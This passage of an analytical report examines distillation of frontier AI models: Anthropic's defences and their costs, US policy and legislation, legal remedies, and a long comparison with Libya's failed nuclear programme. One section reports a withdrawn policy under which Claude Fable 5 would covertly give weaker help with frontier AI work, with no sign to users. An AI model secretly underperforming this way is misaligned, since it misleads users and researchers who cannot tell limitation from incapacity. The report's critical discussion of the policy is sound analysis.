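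The defences also inconvenience some ordinary customers. Developers often replace the early part of a long conversation with a summary, insert reminders, or change the available tools partway through, and any of these can now cause an error. Anthropic offers its own ways to summarize conversations and change tools, but developers have to adapt their software to use them. Those who let the system delete the reasoning instead may pay for considerably more output, presumably because Claude has to redo that reasoning.

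The classifier wrongly blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, and the customer pays for those too. This could still affect many long tasks. If each of a task's 50 requests had a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be

$$1-(1-0.001)^{50}\approx 0.049$$

or about 5%. The true figure is probably lower, since 0.1% is an upper limit and false alarms are likely to cluster in a few unusual kinds of work.

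Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away copiers who would have paid for trillions of tokens. At the price of $1 per million tokens assumed earlier, each trillion would be worth $1 million, so even at much higher prices the loss is probably small for a company of Anthropic's size. But Anthropic has a point about incentives, since a provider that does nothing earns more in the short run by keeping copiers' payments and not spending on defences.

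### The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic had tried a more drastic measure in June. When it released Claude Fable 5, its 319-page system card, a document on the model's abilities and safety, disclosed that Fable would deliberately give weaker help with frontier AI development. This included work such as building pretraining systems, connecting many machines for training, and designing AI chips. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage at length. Anthropic could weaken the help by changing the user's prompt, altering the model's internal activity as it wrote, or using a slightly retrained version. Users would not see any sign of it. Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

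These limits targeted people who wanted Claude to help build a rival model, which is the kind of help a developer short of engineers needs most. They were not aimed at people collecting answers to train on, for whom Anthropic already had visible safeguards.

Researchers objected within hours, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called the policy "appalling". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for its own frontier research while weakening it for everyone else. Hidden limits also make a model hard to evaluate, because a researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model is incapable or has been limited.

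Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the release and apologized. Such requests now visibly go to a weaker model, Opus 4.8, and API customers get a reason. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's statement, in which it explained that a visible safeguard takes longer to build because people can probe it for weaknesses. It said it had chosen a hidden one to release Fable quickly with few false alarms. Anthropic still restricts these requests, though Willison would have preferred it to drop the restriction.

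### NSTM-4 and Congress

Michael Kratsios set out the White House's position in a memorandum of 23 April 2026 known as NSTM-4. He accused foreign organizations, mainly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale. He promised to share information with American companies, help them coordinate their defences and develop best practices with them, but only to "explore" penalties for the copying.

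Defense One's *China has ‘deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns’ to steal US AI models* (2026) quotes a concession in the memo. Kratsios wrote that models made by covert distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original", but "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost. The Berkeley researchers concluded much the same about the ChatGPT imitators of 2023. The concession is hard to reconcile with the September advisory's claim that copying is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, because if copies fall short of the original, a company that mostly copied could hardly have built a model as strong as Kimi K3.

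Antitrust law has hindered coordination between AI companies. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google exchange some information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but were unsure in April how much they could share under American antitrust rules. A copier banned by one provider can therefore try another, which may not know what to look for. The article recommends official guidance like the antitrust authorities' 2014 statement on sharing information about cyberattacks.

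The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved the main bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, the day before the White House memo came out. The bill would give the government 180 days to determine which foreign organizations had carried out extraction campaigns and who had supplied them with false accounts. The government would publish a list of the offenders, and officials would vote on whether to add each one to the Entity List. The president could also decide whether to freeze their assets. Just Security supports this discretion because the threat of sanctions can be used in bargaining.

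The required assessment might be more useful than the sanctions. Just Security, which favours tough action, accepts that the public record "does not yet show how central" distillation is to any particular laboratory's work. It expects the assessment to address this.

The bill had not passed by mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to adopt it. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports a more modest proposal from October, under which the federal standards agency NIST would develop guidance for companies. On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a joint report that recommended imposing costs on illicit extraction. It also found that American firms were helping to supply the data used to train Chinese models, a problem that blacklisting Chinese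 laboratories would only partly address.

Sanctions may not achieve much. The United States put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 over its alleged help to the Chinese military, and Zhipu has since released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3. Freezing a company's assets would be a harsher sanction, but it could disrupt American businesses that have built products on Chinese open-weight models.

### What contract and copyright law offer

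A company's best legal claim against a rival that has copied its model's answers is for breach of contract. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to use outputs to develop competing models, so they can close the account of anyone who does and, in principle, sue for damages. These remedies are of little use against a Chinese laboratory, because the account holder may be fictitious, an American judgment is hard to enforce in China, and someone who buys transcripts from a reseller may never have agreed to the terms.

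Copyright offers even less protection. American law protects only works with a human author, a rule that a federal appeals court upheld in 2025 in *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, so a program or explanation that Claude wrote without much human involvement is probably not copyrighted. AI companies' terms also generally give customers any rights that exist in the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic have argued in court that training on other people's copyrighted work is fair use, so they would struggle to argue the opposite about their own models' text. Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*, calls the question of who owns the data in AI systems "fraught".

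The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a Washington think tank, says existing computer-fraud and trade-secret laws are probably inadequate too. Trade-secret law generally allows people to study a lawfully obtained product and work out how it was made. A copier who used stolen cards or false names is in a weaker legal position, but the model's owner still has to identify the copier.

The Center supports the Model Theft Act but objects to its broad definition of extraction, which relies heavily on breaches of a company's terms of service. A company might then be able to widen the offence by rewriting its terms. Ordinary researchers who study a model by sending it many questions would have reason to worry.

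### Teachers that nobody can withdraw

Anthropic's defences cover only Claude. The company warns that copiers will go to less protected models if other providers do not build similar defences. Copiers might not lose much by switching for simple uses, since outputs from Claude, Gemini and GPT worked about equally well for training models in school mathematics.

Copiers can also buy transcripts, as Anthropic says SenseTime did. On covered models, the new rules stop a buyer from sending another account's encrypted reasoning back to Claude, but the buyer can still train on Claude's answers, code and tool calls.

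Open-weight models are a much larger gap. A developer can't take back downloaded copies of a model, so anyone with enough processors can keep generating as many reasoning traces as they want. Thinking Machines, the American company whose research on on-policy distillation was discussed earlier, used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 for its Inkling model. It didn't need false accounts or access to a closed American service.

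That example also shows how copied abilities could spread. If Moonshot trained K2.5 on any of the answers that Anthropic accuses it of collecting, Thinking Machines may have learned from Claude indirectly, and no check on Anthropic's accounts could have prevented that. Just Security describes similar spread among Chinese laboratories and acknowledges that sanctions on particular companies cannot easily address it.

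An open-weight teacher is still a poor substitute for a closed one in areas where open models are far behind, such as research physics. Closing the APIs would therefore hurt a laboratory most at the frontier, where it wants good examples of something no open model can do.

### Who would lose most

The newsletter Interconnected predicts that closing the route would hurt independent Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax the most. Its writer, who visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in 2026, thinks the independents copy because they lack good data. China has no equivalent of the American firms that pay engineers and consultants to write and grade examples, and one research team told him that the local vendors it had tried were poor. Laboratories inside large companies need copied answers less because they can draw on data from the parent's own products. He thinks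 the setback for the independents would be temporary, because a data industry is much easier to build than advanced chipmaking machines.

The argument about data vendors is convincing, but the contrast with large companies has held up less well. When he wrote, he believed that Anthropic had caught only independent laboratories. Anthropic has since attributed far more exchanges to Alibaba than to all the others combined, and has also accused Xiaomi. ByteDance, which reportedly refused to copy, fell behind smaller rivals in language models despite the huge amounts of data from its own apps, which suggests that product data can't fully replace good worked examples.

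He also suggests that America might keep its lead by allowing some distillation, because a student model can never surpass its teacher. That last claim is too strong, because K2-V2 beat one of its teachers, Qwen3-32B, in competition mathematics, and a developer can keep training the student with reinforcement learning after distillation.

If CNAS is right that copying speeds up China's whole AI ecosystem, closing the route would also slow companies that never copied an American model. By November, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* was describing a severe threat to Chinese developers from American companies and the American government together, including a new Commerce Department rule.

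Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and expects that interval to stretch to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). There is no comparable estimate for losing access to Claude's answers. Washington and the American laboratories are restricting both at once, so it will be hard to tell which restriction caused any delay.

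Developers much weaker than Moonshot have less to lose from closed APIs. MBZUAI built K2 Think from a free base model and free traces, and the s1 team got a better model when it switched from Gemini's traces to R1's. These weaker developers would lose far more if Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot stopped publishing their models. The House Homeland Security Committee believes that Chinese developers gave models away to make other countries dependent on them, and that they have now begun to charge. If the Chinese developers keep their best models closed as a result, weaker developers will lose their strongest free teacher models and the base models they build on.

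## Libya's purchased nuclear programme: a shortcut that failed

Every developer that OpenAI, Anthropic or the American agencies accuse of copying could already build models, so these cases don't show what copying would do for an organization without that ability. Libya's nuclear weapons programme offers a rough parallel. From 1989 Libya bought designs, machines and parts from a smuggling network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist. When it gave up the programme in December 2003, it had not enriched any uranium.

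### What Libya bought and what it got running

Libya set up an atomic energy establishment in 1973 and started a Soviet-built research reactor in 1981. A foreign expert then spent about a decade helping Libyan technicians build a centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium. He left in 1992 without producing one that worked. These details come from the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008), which summarises what the agency's inspectors learned after Libya opened its sites.

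Khan first offered to sell Libya the technology in January 1984. According to Libya, the official who met him thought it too demanding for the country's resources and skills, and the government turned down the offer. It changed its mind a few years later.

| Date | What Libya obtained | What it did with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | A uranium-processing plant in modules, from a Japanese company | Assembled part of it and never ran it |
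| 1989–1991 | Information on centrifuges from Khan | Decided that it had paid too much |
| 1997 | 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more | Tested one successfully by October 2000, then began linking machines into groups but finished none |
| 2000–2003 | Two centrifuges of a newer type, then parts towards an order for 10,000 | Could not complete any from the parts, because essential ones never arrived |
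| 2001 or 2002 | Documents on weapon design | Nothing, as far as the IAEA could find |

Braut-Hegghammer's *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (2016), based on the research for her book *Unclear Physics*, reports that the programme's scientists often failed to turn up for work. Her article *Why some dictators are more likely to get nuclear weapons* (Good Authority, 2016) adds that some disliked the commute and others had second jobs because the pay was so low. The government could not simply dismiss them because Libya had too few scientists, and the Egyptians it hired to fill the gaps went on strike in 1977. Telephones and photocopiers did not work. Nobody knew how to repair the broken laboratory equipment, and staff left some new equipment unopened for fear that the unsteady power supply would ruin it.

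She traces much of this to Muammar Gaddafi, who dismantled most of Libya's state institutions in the 1970s to keep power for himself. He also had no reliable way to find out how the programme was going. In interviews she describes in the Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb*, both Gaddafi's son Saif al-Islam and the programme's last director said Libya had been five years from a weapon in 2003, which she calls clearly unrealistic.

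### Hymans's explanation

In *Botching the Bomb*, Hymans (2012) argues that Libya's failure was typical of its time. All seven countries that began dedicated weapons projects before 1970 succeeded, after about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, six had failed by 2012, three had succeeded after about 17 years on average, and Iran's project was still going. If early and late projects had the same chance of success, a split this uneven would occur only about one time in 100.

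The trend is odd, because the technology became easier to obtain during the same period. Hymans attributes it mainly to management. Nuclear scientists do good work when they have enough resources, control over how they work and some commitment to the project. Most of the later projects belonged to neo-patrimonial states, in which the ruler governs through personal loyalty. Leaders there tend to meddle in technical decisions, and employees learn to avoid drawing attention to themselves.

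His best example is from Iraq. In 1987 Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, asked the head of the centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The man thought it would take two years but was afraid to say so, and said one. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and an expensive part cracked on its first test.

Hymans thinks foreign help seldom rescues such a project, because a state that cannot manage its own scientists is not much better at managing what it buys. He points out that inspectors found many of Libya's purchases still in their packing crates. The crates are weaker evidence than they seem, since the newer parts began arriving in bulk only in December 2002, and Libya had moved its equipment that April for security reasons. The slow start is stronger evidence, since Libya received 20 assembled machines in 1997 and took about three years to get one through a test.

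A weak state may also be unable to tell whether the help is any good. After the Second World War, Argentina's president, Juan Perón, put an Austrian physicist named Ronald Richter in charge of his nuclear programme. In 1951 Perón announced that Richter had achieved controlled fusion. Richter had not, and Perón learned this when people abroad ridiculed the claim.

### Objections to Hymans

*Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013) collects three reviews of the book and Hymans's reply. All three reviewers accept that bad management slowed the later projects, but two doubt that the type of state explains the bad management. Matthew Fuhrmann points out that the Soviet Union was neo-patrimonial and still ran the second most efficient project in history. China also succeeded under Mao. Hymans replies that institutions create tendencies that capable people can sometimes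 resist, and he credits a Chinese general, Nie Rongzhen, with shielding the scientists from political interference.

Gaurav Kampani goes further and questions the Iraqi evidence. Saddam left his scientists largely alone between 1981 and 1987, and they achieved little. Kampani blames the chief scientist's own management style, a shortage of technical staff and weak industry. He also asks why the same regime managed to build missiles and chemical weapons.

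Braut-Hegghammer's research supports the same conclusion. She finds that neither Iraq's programme nor Libya's was micromanaged most of the time, and that both suffered from too little supervision. Too little supervision seems the better explanation for Libya, because a meddling dictator does not explain empty laboratories and broken photocopiers. She and Hymans disagree outright about Iraq. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait, and notes that it was making progress with equipment bought in Germany and elsewhere. Hymans thinks the programme had already collapsed because of internal problems.

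Successful programmes that had outside help are harder for Hymans to explain. Fuhrmann cites India, which clearly benefited from foreign assistance with civilian nuclear power. Hymans replies that India had unusually strong institutions for a developing country, and that he claims only that badly run projects gain much less from help than well-run ones and are sometimes harmed by it. This is reasonable but hard to test without a good independent measure of how well a state is run, and Hymans admits that the index he used is crude.

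Pakistan also succeeded, using centrifuge plans that Khan had stolen from a European company. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, doubts that the theft saved time. The plans were incomplete and inaccurate, and did not explain the designers' choices. He cites an estimate that Pakistan needed six years to reach a working design, while countries that developed their own took two years on average. North Korea also bought from Khan and later made centrifuges itself, but its first nuclear test, in 2006, did not depend on them.

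Scott Kemp, who made the estimate, studied centrifuge development in twenty countries and argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that even developing countries may now have the technical ability to make nuclear weapons. If he is right, bad management is less of a barrier than Hymans believes, though Libya clearly did not overcome it.

Countries have had more success building nuclear weapons by training scientists abroad than by buying foreign equipment. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* reports that successful programmes almost always relied on the country's own scientists, many of whom had studied abroad and come home.

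Libya may also not have tried very hard. Montgomery mentions that Gaddafi may have wanted the programme largely as a bargaining chip, and Braut-Hegghammer finds that his interest in it came and went. Libya is therefore a poor guide to what a weak but determined state could do with the same purchases.

### Absorptive capacity

Libya lacked what business researchers call absorptive capacity. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, define it as a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and put it to commercial use. They argue that this ability depends mostly on what the firm already knows about related subjects. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students learning it as their first programming language.

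Companies that do their own research are better at using other people's, so Cohen and Levinthal treat research spending as an investment in both new results and the ability to learn from outsiders. This ability builds up slowly, and a company that neglects a field early may find it very hard to catch up. Hiring one brilliant expert is not enough, because somebody has to understand what the expert brings in, and people in different departments need to know who can use it.

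Montgomery applies the term to Khan's customers and quotes Khan as saying that the Libyans and Iranians lacked the infrastructure, trained staff and know-how. The Libyan official had said much the same in 1984.

### How far the comparison with distillation holds

The comparison does not fit supervised fine-tuning, because Libya bought machinery for making a product, while a developer copying a stronger model gets samples of the product itself, answers like those it wants its own model to write. A government that buys thousands of processors and leaves half of them in boxes would be a closer AI equivalent of Libya's programme.

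The parts shipped to Libya were useless without the ones that never arrived. Copied answers, by contrast, are useful almost immediately to anyone with public training software and a published base model, as the small s1 team showed. They can help even when many are wrong, as many of s1's were.

Mistakes in imitation training also waste far less time. In the roughly three years Libya took to test one centrifuge, the 16 processors that trained s1 could have repeated the 26-minute run about 60,000 times. A developer that chooses a bad teacher model can see the problem in test scores within days and start again from a saved copy of its own model.

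Absorptive capacity still matters in distillation, but the base model supplies part of it, since its pretraining largely determines what it can learn from a set of answers. A newcomer can download a good base model that took another company years to develop and train it further, whereas Khan had nothing comparable to sell.

The newcomer still has to build its own organization. Large-scale reinforcement learning needs people who can keep the machines running and work out why a run has gone wrong. A team like Libya's, whose members had second jobs and whose managers punished bad news, might never finish such a run. It could keep fine-tuning on other models' outputs, but it would struggle with most of the work that Moonshot and Zhipu did after that stage.

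AI models may weaken even this part of the comparison, because they can do some of the engineering, as Anthropic says Claude did for SenseTime. Libya needed people to install its centrifuges and diagnose their faults. A weak developer would still need someone able to judge whether Claude's work was sound, or it could end up in Perón's position. Nobody has yet documented a badly run organization reaching the frontier this way, and it is hard to say how much skilled supervision the work will need as the models improve.

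In one respect, a developer copying frontier AI has a harder task than a state seeking its first nuclear weapon. The state has a fixed goal, which others first reached in the 1940s. The AI frontier advances every few months, so a developer that comes close to it by copying soon has to do so again.

Libya's case also suggests caution about the counts of exchanges that Anthropic published in 2026. American intelligence analysts considered Libya inept until 1999, when they estimated that it might have a weapon by 2015. After learning how much it was buying, they changed the estimate in 2001 to as early as 2007. *Case Study*, the Libya chapter of a report by a presidential commission on American intelligence, concludes that the analysts knew fairly accurately what Libya had bought but often mistook buying for ability. The commission thought this was partly because so much of their information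 was about purchases. Anthropic is in a similar position because it can see what a rival requests from Claude but very little of what the rival's staff can do with the answers.
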